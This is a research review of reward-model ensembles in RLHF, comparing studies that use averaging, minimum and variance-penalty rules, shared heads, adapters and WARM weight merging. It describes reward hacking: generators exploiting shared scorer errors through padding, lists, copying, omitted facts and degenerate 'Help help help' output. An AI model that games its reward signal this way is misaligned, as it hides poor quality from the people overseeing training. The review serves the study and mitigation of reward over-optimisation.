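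The members' disagreement during training helps to explain why the conservative rules did better than the plain mean. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the generator maximised the mean, but rose by only about 20% when the objective included a variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the generator towards answers on which the members disagreed strongly. The variance clearly depended on the candidate, whereas a variance penalty would be useless if the members' errors were normal with the same variance on every candidate.

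Disagreement among an ensemble's members seems to be less useful on ordinary answers. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, who used an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which comparisons to label next. This method worked no better than choosing comparisons at random.

Disagreement was also much higher from the start when labels were noisy, even though all five members were trained on the same wrong labels. Presumably the seed affected which of those labels each network fitted. That would give the members more errors they didn't share, which are the kind averaging removes, and would explain why ensembles helped more with noisy labels.

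### Size, data and settings

Coste and colleagues varied the main settings one at a time:

- **Scorer size.** Larger scorers gave higher gold scores, and ensembles improved on them at every size. Even when the scorers were about as large as the generator, the conservative rules still helped. An ensemble can therefore add to the benefit of a larger scorer, and it needs no new pretraining.
- **Amount of data.** The benefits of more comparisons and of ensembling also added up.
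- **Number of members.** Four members did noticeably better than three, and five did about as well as four. The variance formula would predict a smoother pattern. At an error correlation of 0.5, three, four and five members are equivalent to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.67 independent scorers, so the jump from three to four may owe something to which scorers happened to be included.
- **Penalty weight.** Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well.
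- **Label noise.** The advantage of ensembles persisted with 35% of labels flipped.
- **Length of training.** With a KL weight of 0.01 and 25% noise, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable for 10,000 steps. The researchers conclude that ensembling removes the need for early stopping, but this rests on one scorer size and one dataset.

Plots of individual scorers suggest another advantage of ensembles. Optimising against the scorer with the highest loss on unseen comparisons did not lead to over-optimisation, while optimising against some scorers with lower losses did. An engineer who trains a single scorer therefore can't tell from this loss, the usual test, whether the scorer is good. An ensemble reduces the risk of relying on a bad one.

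### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model lets researchers measure true quality throughout optimisation, but only by defining quality as the gold model's score. If the gold model overrates long answers and every scorer learns the same preference from its labels, the simulation does not count that preference as an error.

One of Coste and colleagues' sample prompts asks for the nearest airport to Seattle. The generator trained on a single scorer wrote a long answer that repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". The generator trained with the variance penalty wrote a more varied answer, but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. The researchers describe the conservative rules' answers as strong, and a gold model that can't check facts could easily overrate them too.

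The simulated label noise is also unusually easy for a scorer to handle. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, the other 75% still favour the better answer, so enough data would reveal the right ranking. Human mistakes often follow a pattern, such as favouring confident answers, and more data then strengthens that preference in every member of the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, found ensembles less effective. Coste and colleagues called for tests with other data and larger models, and asked whether ensembles would still help if the scorers were retrained during optimisation.

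### Other models, and fresh comparisons

The basic finding holds for very different scorers. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, trained scorers with fewer than 0.6 million parameters on embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text. They averaged ten of these scorers and also tested ensembles of decision trees. The experiments covered answers from three generators of 2 to 8 billion parameters, 500 to 10,000 comparisons, and label error rates from about 5% to 45%. Errors were more likely when two answers were close in quality, which is more realistic than flipping labels at a uniform rate. Averaging helped, but the gain was smaller when about 5% of labels or fewer were wrong. Coste and colleagues also found larger gains with noisy labels.

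Results with larger generators are less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter generator, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and scorers of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They report that most of the existing defences they tried did not prevent over-optimisation, and attribute the failure of their four-member ensembles to all the members overrating the same unfamiliar answers. Coste and colleagues' ensembles also over-optimised somewhat without a KL penalty, so the two studies conflict only if Dai and colleagues used one with their ensembles.

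Dai and colleagues' evidence on unfamiliar answers is more informative than their comparison. They trained each scorer to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) as well as the reward, so that they could identify answers containing tokens that were implausible given the scorer's training data. A single scorer agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving answers without such tokens, but on only 58.1% of those involving answers with them. Answers with implausible tokens became more common as training went on. Their method, BSPO, assigns these tokens the lowest possible value, which discourages the generator from using them. In their tests, the gold score kept rising with BSPO.

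Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current generator's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues, a 410-million-parameter generator and scorers of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest generator wrote a pair of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new scorer and optimised a generator against it.

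After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive when the researchers restarted the generator from its original state each time, although some over-optimisation remained. Training one new scorer on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. With the smaller scorers, averaging the scores from all rounds' scorers worked no better than using the latest scorer. With 160-million-parameter scorers, taking either the mean or the minimum of their scores worked much better and came close to the single scorer trained on all the data.

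This only partly answers Coste and colleagues' question about retraining. They trained every ensemble member on the full dataset, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained each member on a single round, so the oldest had no training on the kind of answer that later generators wrote. An ensemble of several scorers retrained on all the data in every round might do better. The results do suggest that it is more useful to train a new scorer on old comparisons than to keep the scorers originally trained on them in the ensemble.

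### Answers pushed in the wrong direction

Newer reinforcement-learning algorithms often draw a group of answers to each prompt and compare their scores. If answer j scores r_j, its advantage is A_j = r_j − (the group's average score). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, so a scoring error that changes the sign of an answer's advantage makes training change that answer's probability in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a single scorer to measure how easily this could happen.

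If the score is w · h, with h the answer's vector and w the reward head, the advantage is w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average vector. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change in w that could flip the sign has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but their vectors lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training still favours the typical answer, though less strongly, but makes the unusual one less probable.

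The calculation resembles applying the minimum rule to an ensemble with unlimited members. For an answer with a positive advantage, the adjusted value is the lowest that any reward head within distance ε of w would give. These heads all share the same network up to the last layer, so the method can miss errors in h.

Ono and colleagues compared it with a three-member ensemble that subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following AlpacaFarm instructions, with generators from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the generator's final answer to a reference answer.

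| Task and generator | Before training | Single scorer | Three-member ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
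| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than a single scorer on all four summarisation tests. On AlpacaFarm it did better, but only because training on a single scorer made the generator worse, while training on the ensemble left it about as good as before. SignCert-PO beat the ensemble on every test, although on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B it did no better than a single scorer, and BSPO beat both with 78.3%.

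The collapse to 6.1% is the hardest result to reconcile with Coste and colleagues' findings. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single scorer, with 410 million parameters against 1 billion, but three full-size members gave only 5.9%. One sample from the ensemble-trained generator was a summary that soon became "Help help help". A judge from an unrelated model family also ranked this generator last among the trained ones, so the result doesn't depend on a single gold model. A possible cause is that the penalty favours answers to which the members give similar scores, including bad answers that they all score too highly. Ono and colleagues also found that a single scorer in this setting agreed with the gold model only 52.9% of the time during training, and averaging three scorers that are barely better than chance can't help much.

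The comparison may still be unfair to ensembles. It used three members, the size that did noticeably worse in Coste and colleagues' tests, and four of the six ensemble results, those after the first two rows, come from only one run each. Ono and colleagues say they chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, but they list no penalty weights tried for the ensemble. Their own method depends heavily on this tuning. With Pythia 1B, its win rate ranged from 20.3% to 60.0% as they varied the setting that determines ε, and an engineer without a gold model would have to choose that setting some other way.

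Early stopping would have achieved nearly as much, since with Pythia 1B the generator trained on a single scorer peaked at a win rate of 55.8% before falling to 21.0%. Most of the advantage over a single scorer therefore came from avoiding the later decline, and only a few points came from a higher peak. Retraining the scorer during optimisation also raised the single scorer's final win rate to 57.6%, and combining retraining with SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%.

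## Reward-model ensembles tested on human preference data

Human labellers' mistakes are more systematic than the random label flips in a gold-model simulation. An early test of reward-model ensembles on human comparisons gave a discouraging result.

### Disagreement that barely tracked error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, asked whether disagreement among an ensemble's members shows where the ensemble is wrong. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model, mostly a version with 417 million parameters, on the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Each member started with a different random reward head and trained on a different sample of the data, in which each comparison had an equal chance of being counted twice or left out.

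Using the ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random, even though there were about 93,000 comparisons from which to choose 4,096.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed a known right answer for every comparison, so they trained an "oracle" model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was only about 0.25 with three members. The highest correlation in any of their tests was 0.36, with 42 members, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. Even this may be an overestimate, because the tests did not count errors that the ensemble shared with the oracle.

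Disagreement can be more useful after a search for exploits, as in the attacks of Bukharin and colleagues. Still, Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members could not differ much because they all came from the same pretrained model and stayed close to it. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models instead.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested reward-model ensembles on human preference data in 2023. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and which part of the web text collection the model was trained on.

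They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they could build two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, each member came from a different pretrained model. In the other, the members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, much like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues.

Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a dialogue assistant. The third was to write news summaries that the source article supports. Its reward models learned from individually labelled examples to judge whether one text supports another.

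The researchers used two larger models as proxies for true quality. One was a T5-XXL reward model fine-tuned on the same data as the scorers. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. The researchers prompted it to choose between the optimised generator's answer and the starting generator's. They repeated each comparison eight times in each order and used the majority choice.

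### A common zero for the scores

The comparison loss stays the same if all of a member's scores for a prompt shift by a constant, and this constant can differ between members. Taking the minimum or median across members can therefore select the wrong answer, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to give the scores a common zero before combining them.

Suppose two of three members score answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the third scores A at 0 and B at 1. A has the higher median, 1 to 0. Adding 10 to both of the first member's scores and subtracting 10 from both of the second's changes no member's preference, but A's scores become 11, −9 and 0, and B's become 10, −10 and 1, so B now has the higher median. When the constants added to the members' scores are far apart, the median always comes from the member with the middle constant and the minimum from the member with the lowest, so the ensemble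 is no better than a single scorer.

The remedy is an extra term in the loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ) + η · ( r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected) )².

The first part is the ordinary comparison loss. The second is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite. With η = 0.01, the value used in the paper, scores of 7 and 5 incur a penalty of 1.44, while scores of 1 and −1 incur none. The first part is the same in both cases, so training moves the scores towards 1 and −1 without changing the ranking. (The paper prints its formula as a quantity to maximise but adds the extra term with a plus sign, which would push the sum away from zero. The version above follows the stated aim.)

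Other forms of regularisation may not fix the zero point of the scores. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) points out that adding imaginary wins and losses to every match-up pulls the scores closer together but doesn't fix their zero point. The factuality models needed no term to fix it, because a label on a single text already fixes the level of its score.

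### Equal accuracy, different choices

Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation below one percentage point across the 25 models.

The reward models differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model select the best of n summaries and the others score that summary. The table gives the average scores for the 3-billion-parameter models.

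| Candidates | Model that chose | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Regardless of the number of candidates, models with the same pretraining as the choosing model measured about 89% of the gain it measured, and models with different pretraining measured about 76%. Larger models didn't close the gap, since the smallest models with different pretraining measured about 80% at 64 candidates.

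Normally distributed noise would produce a constant share. If all the models' scores vary by about the same amount, the share equals the correlation between two models' scores. On that assumption, about 11% of a score's variance is specific to one model when the pretraining is the same, and about 24% when it differs. Averaging five members removes four fifths of that part, or about 9% and 19% of the total variance. The variance common to all the models combines true quality and shared error, which can't be separated using the scores alone.

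The differences affected which answer ranked first. Given 64 summaries, two of the largest models ranked the same one first 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% of the time if they had different pretraining. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings differ more, especially under a weak KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification: the training data do not determine how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Underspecification also weakens a common check, in which one reward model trains the generator and another measures the result. Bai and colleagues used this check in 2022 with two reward models trained on separate comparisons. Both came from base models pretrained on the same data, so the check may have understated reward hacking.

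### Gains in best-of-n

Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models in best-of-n, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than the other kind. The table shows how often T5-XXL scored the chosen answer above one from the starting generator. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores to choose from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and scorer size | Single scorer | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
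|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, different pretraining more than doubled the ensemble's advantage over a single scorer at every size. The effect on dialogue was smaller.

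An engineer could instead spend the computation on one larger scorer. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining (3.85 billion parameters in total) did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and slightly better on dialogue. However, five of the smallest models did much worse on summaries than a single 770-million-parameter model, despite having more parameters in total.

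The aggregation rule mattered less than which scorers were in the ensemble. The mean usually performed best or close to it. On summaries, with the largest scorers and different pretraining, the minimum reached 88.3% and the mean 90.0%. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest scorers on summaries.

Evaluation with PaLM 2, which covered only the largest scorers, mostly confirmed these results. Ensembles did significantly better than single scorers on both tasks. On summaries, ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members shared it, but on dialogue the difference was not significant.

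### Reinforcement learning under two evaluators

For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate generator at each of several KL penalty weights, running each for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. The ensembles again used the mean. The table gives T5-XXL's average score for the dialogue generators, and each pair of rows compares a stronger penalty with a weaker one.

| Scorer size and penalty weight | Single scorer | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
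|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 220 million, 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 770 million, 0.05 | 1.83 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| 770 million, 0.025 | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion, 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 3 billion, 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

With a single scorer, weakening the penalty lowered the score at all three scorer sizes, which is over-optimisation. With either kind of ensemble, weakening the penalty lowered the score only for the smallest scorers, and the drop was much smaller when the ensemble members had been pretrained differently.

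Results on summarisation were similar. With 770-million-parameter scorers, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the T5-XXL score from 1.66 to 1.56 for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for ensembles whose members didn't. With the smallest scorers, every method over-optimised. With the largest, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same under the weakest penalty (2.36 and 2.37), so diversity in pretraining mattered most when the individual scorers were weaker.

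The results were less favourable when PaLM 2 was the evaluator instead of T5-XXL. Ensembles still beat single scorers, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining achieved equal or better win rates at a lower KL divergence. But in more cases, the trained generator's win rate fell as the KL divergence grew, even with the largest scorers. T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the scorers, so it probably shared some of the errors that the generator exploited.

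Ensembles brought only small gains on factual news summaries, and how their members had been pretrained made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that every scorer rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little.

### Exploits that the members shared

To see what the generators had learned, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the answers of a generator trained on the mean score of an ensemble with those of generators trained on its individual members. The members had 770 million parameters each and differed in their pretraining. They found five changes in the answers that the ensemble did not prevent.

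In dialogue, about half of the generator's answers were lists after training on the ensemble. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple count in the training data would have given no warning. Training on each of three of the five members alone also raised the generator's share of lists to about half. An exploit can therefore survive averaging without strong support from every member. The researchers examined this only for the mean, so taking the minimum score might have worked better here.

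Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest overlap between a summary and its post. Human labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, but the generator's summaries were far longer and copied far more than any in the comparisons.

The factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The scorers may have judged factual support correctly, since an article is more likely to support "A man appeared in court" than a sentence that also gives his age, the charge and the date. The fault is that they didn't measure usefulness, and adding ensemble members with the same target can't correct that.

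Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members probably share exploits because they extrapolate in similar ways far from their training data, though the researchers do not test this separately. Earlier work had found that members disagree usefully on borderline cases but too little on inputs very different from those they trained on. Optimisation moves the generator towards such inputs, where all the members may be wrong in the same direction.

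Penalising disagreement may not help. Suppose three ensemble members have learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence. Ten useless sentences then add 9, 10 and 11 points. The minimum is 9, and the mean minus the standard deviation, one of the rules in the paper, is about 9.2. Under both rules the reward keeps growing with length, because the disagreement grows no faster than the mean. A variance penalty grows with the square of the number of extra sentences and would eventually lower the score, but with a weight of 0.5 the score would not peak until 150 extra sentences.

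The paper recommends methods that detect how far an answer lies from the training data. Dai and colleagues later took this approach with BSPO, which penalises implausible tokens.

### Why the simulation looked more promising

Several differences between the studies could explain why Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues.

The best-supported explanation for the differing results is how the ensembles were evaluated. When T5-XXL was the only evaluator, ensembles whose members had different pretraining over-optimised only if the scorers were small, which is close to what Coste and colleagues reported. The exploits became clear when the researchers also evaluated the answers with a model trained on other data, measured their length, and counted the lists and numbers in them. The simulation by Coste and colleagues had no second evaluator to reveal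 errors that the scorers had learned from the gold model.

The labels probably mattered too, because the ensemble members are more likely to share errors learned from labellers' common habits than errors caused by random label flips.

Diversity can't explain the gap, because the members in the simulation shared their pretraining and so should have been easier to exploit than Google's more varied ensembles. It may explain a smaller difference, in how well penalising disagreement worked. The penalty clearly helped Coste and colleagues in reinforcement learning. In Google's tests with the smallest scorers and the weakest penalty, subtracting the standard deviation also helped when members shared their pretraining, raising the dialogue score from 0.04 to 0.24, but it lowered the score from 1.22 to 0.64 when their pretraining differed. Summaries followed the same pattern with smaller differences.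 Disagreement between members with different pretraining may reflect harmless differences as well as exploits.

Coste and colleagues also trained their generators less, usually stopping after 3,000 steps and tracking quality along the way, while Google trained its generators for 20,000 steps at five times the learning rate. A generator that stops early may not yet have found the highest-scoring answers its KL penalty allows. However, the ensembles in the simulation stayed stable in a 10,000-step run, so the number of steps is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

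### What later work has added

Later research supports the emphasis on pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, to find which ones each reward model rated highest and lowest. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma, and the base models' own word probabilities differed in the same ways. The differences between reward models persisted when the researchers trained new ones and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Ensemble members built on the same base model are therefore likely to share its biases. Google's five T5 models differed only in their seed and sample of text, so an ensemble drawn from different model families might be more varied than any that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

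The exploits are still common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies five biases in newer preference models, including length and list formatting. But the direction of an error can change between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) padded correct answers to school maths problems without changing the result. An older reward model preferred the padded versions, while some newer ones overcorrected and marked them down. Averaging older and newer models might cancel part of the length error, but models trained with the same recent method could all penalise an answer that needs to be long.

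Removing one known bias from every ensemble member may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several superficial features, correcting one redirects optimisation towards the others. For example, the members of an ensemble could all still reward flattery after their bias towards length is removed.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four existing reward models together provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, and that model's noise looks like an error that all four share.

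A second test avoided that problem by using maths problems with known answers. A small generator wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and only about 3% of the answers were correct. A perfect scorer could have selected a correct answer for about 37% of the problems. Selecting by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with an average of about 7.2% when each model was used alone. The 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points. Using the minimum score, a disagreement penalty or weights fitted to the models' errors did not select detectably better answers than the plain mean. Because so few answers were correct, the test could have missed modest differences between these rules.

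## Cheaper ensembles through shared backbones, adapters and merged weights

An ensemble of k full reward models needs k times the memory of one model and has to process every answer k times. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that one 1.1-billion-parameter reward model scored a batch of 32 answers in 0.38 seconds, while an ensemble of four took 1.54 seconds. Memory can be the tighter limit in reinforcement learning, because the reward models have to fit alongside the generator. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used three 7-billion-parameter reward models for best-of-n, but report that they couldn't load them all during reinforcement learning.

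Ensembles can save memory by sharing parameters between members, and some of these also need only one scoring pass. But members that share more of their network probably also share more of their errors.

### Several heads on one network

The design that uses the least memory and compute gives one network several reward heads, each computing a score w · h from the network's vector h with its own weights w. All the heads use the same h, so the network runs only once per input. If the network has M parameters and each head has L, k heads on one network need M + kL parameters, compared with k(M + L) for k separate models. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 entries, so each extra head adds about 4,096 parameters.

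All the heads read the same vector and learn from the same comparisons, so they differ only in their random starting values. Training tends to erase even that difference. For a fixed network, the comparison loss is convex in w, so different heads cannot settle in separate valleys. Each training step also moves a head only along differences between the vectors of preferred and rejected answers, so the heads stay different mainly in directions where the training answers hardly vary. This disagreement could be useful, because an answer unlike the training data may differ from it in those directions. But if the network gives an exploit the same vector as a good answer, every head overrates it.

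*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested three heads and used the minimum of their scores. The generator and the scorers had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Training on a single scorer produced the usual rise and fall in the gold score. The three heads largely prevented the fall and reached about the same gold scores as three separate models. The paper shows this result only as curves, averaged over three seeds, and gives no figure for how close the scores were.

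The multi-head model also took roughly a ninth as much computation to train as the separate models. It needed one pass through the comparisons, while the separate models needed three each. With only one pass, the separate models failed to prevent over-optimisation.

However, the full ensemble may have been weaker than necessary. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they understood earlier work to show no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues had found four members noticeably better than three.

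### Small adapters on a common network

Low-rank adapters let each member change the network itself, but only slightly. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, an adapter adds a product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. Training changes A and B and leaves W alone. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 parameters and W has nearly 17 million. Each member has its own adapters and its own head, so two members can give the same answer different vectors. The economy is mostly in memory. Since the adapters alter the calculation inside the network, k members still need k passes to produce k scores.

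Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared ensembles of three separate models, three heads on a shared network, and three adapters on a shared network. They found that adapters alone weren't enough, because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore trained the whole network with three heads on one set of comparisons, then froze it and trained the adapters and heads on a second set, labelled by people.

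In best-of-n with 50 to 200 candidates, the adapter ensemble and the three separate models did best. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with those of an older model, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. This is good evidence that the adapter ensemble performed nearly as well as a full ensemble of the same size.

The evidence that adapters beat multiple heads in reinforcement learning is weaker. On MT-Bench, the generator trained against the adapter ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the one trained against the multi-head ensemble scored 4.20 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. The adapter ensemble also finished its training on the human comparisons, which may account for some of its lead. The same table gives 4.16 for separate reward models, but according to the text this run was impossible, so that figure can't serve as a baseline.

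### Pushing the adapters apart

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapters did not differ enough for their disagreement to be a useful warning. They stacked the A matrices of five members into one tall matrix and added a term to the training objective that rewards a high value of

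diversity = (sum of singular values) / √(sum of squared singular values).

The singular values measure how far the rows of the stacked matrix extend in independent directions. Suppose each of the five members has an A with a single row of length 1. If all five rows are identical, the stacked matrix has one non-zero singular value and the ratio is 1. If the rows are all at right angles to each other, it has five equal singular values and the ratio is √5, or about 2.24.

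This makes the members' parameters different but doesn't guarantee useful differences between their scores. Two adapters can use different features of an answer and still both score longer answers higher. Another problem is that the rest of the objective applies the comparison loss to the members' average score, not to each member's score. The loss is the same whether two members score an answer at 3 and −1 or both score it at 1, so some of their disagreement may be unrelated to error.

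The gains in accuracy were modest. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and human comparisons of dialogue, a single fully fine-tuned scorer picked the preferred answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% for an ensemble of five ordinary adapters and 72.0% for five diverse ones. With a much smaller model on summaries, the three accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points of one another. Zhai and colleagues also report improved calibration, but the small improvements mean little because stated confidence was still wrong by about 50 percentage points on average (all the calibration errors are close to 0.5).

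The diversity term had a clearer effect during optimisation. Disagreement among ordinary adapters rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50 nats, after which it hardly distinguished good answers from over-optimised ones. With the diversity term, disagreement rose more gradually, so it remained informative for longer.

Even so, a generator trained on the diverse adapters' mean score over-optimised badly. Zhai and colleagues then used

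reward = mean − β · (standard deviation − its average so far),

and in their summarisation test this removed the over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues had also found that penalising disagreement matters most in reinforcement learning. The penalised generator reached lower proxy scores but higher gold scores, and the researchers suspect that the penalty also discourages some good but unfamiliar answers.

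The main comparison, with a single fully fine-tuned scorer, shows that the combined method helped, but not how it compares with five full models using the same penalty.

### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, went further and merged the members into one model before using it. They fine-tuned M reward models from the same pretrained network and averaged each parameter across them:

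φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

Training still costs M times as much, but the result has the size and speed of a single scorer.

Such averaging would normally ruin a neural network. Suppose a scorer has two internal units, one measuring an answer's accuracy (a) and the other its rudeness (b), and its score is a − 2b. A second network with the same units in the opposite order gives identical scores. If we average the two networks position by position, both units measure (a + b)/2 and have an output weight of −0.5. The merged score is −0.5(a + b), which penalises accuracy.

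Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network avoid this because fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, so the units keep their positions. Ramé and colleagues checked that merging two such reward models produced one at least as accurate as expected from the two separately. They varied the members by changing the data order, learning rate and other settings, and by starting from different checkpoints of the same earlier training run.

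Merging weights requires ensemble members that share a pretrained network, so it cannot use members with different pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. A merged model also gives only one score, so one cannot take the minimum across members or penalise their disagreement.

### How averaged weights differ from averaged scores

When the members' parameters are close together, the score changes roughly linearly with the parameters, so averaging weights gives nearly the same result as averaging scores. In Ramé and colleagues' tests with clean labels, the two methods had almost equal accuracy.

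Averaging members' scores and averaging their parameters have different effects when training labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many members gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Merging the members averages both the part of the network that detects the feature and the part that uses it, so the weight is proportional to p². A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods, while one that a fifth of runs learn keeps 20% of its weight if we average scores and 4% if we average parameters.

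The 4% applies to a very large number of models. Under the same assumptions, merging M models gives an expected weight of p² + p(1 − p)/M. For p = 0.2, this is 12% with two models and about 7% with six. Merging more models should therefore help, as it did in the experiments.

Features that differ from run to run are often accidental, such as the details a network uses to memorise a mislabelled example. Ramé and colleagues trained two reward models with 25% of the labels swapped. The models reproduced nearly half of the swapped labels, whereas a model that ignored the swaps would have matched only about a quarter of them. Merging the two models' weights reproduced fewer swapped labels than averaging their scores. The merged model was also slightly less accurate on correctly labelled training examples but more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar generators. They call this last gain large,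 but the plotted differences are at most about two percentage points.

In this formula, if every run learns to reward length, p is 1 and merging removes none of that bias. Ramé and colleagues give this example as a limitation. Merging also nearly erases a useful feature that only a few runs learn. *Helping or Herding?* had already shown that length bias survives when scores are averaged, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes both ensembles and weight-averaged reward models as leaving exploitable blind spots.

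### WARM in long training runs

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a large language model, PaLM-L, to label the training comparisons and later to judge the results. To track quality throughout training, they used a separate reward model that was larger than the scorers and pretrained differently.

In best-of-n with up to 1,000 candidates, the merged models chose better summaries than either of the two best single scorers or the average of their outputs. This held with clean labels and with 25% of the labels swapped.

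In reinforcement learning, quality eventually collapsed with every scorer, but merging more models delayed the collapse. The best generator, trained for 3,500 steps on six merged models, beat one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single scorer in 79.4% of comparisons. Merging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

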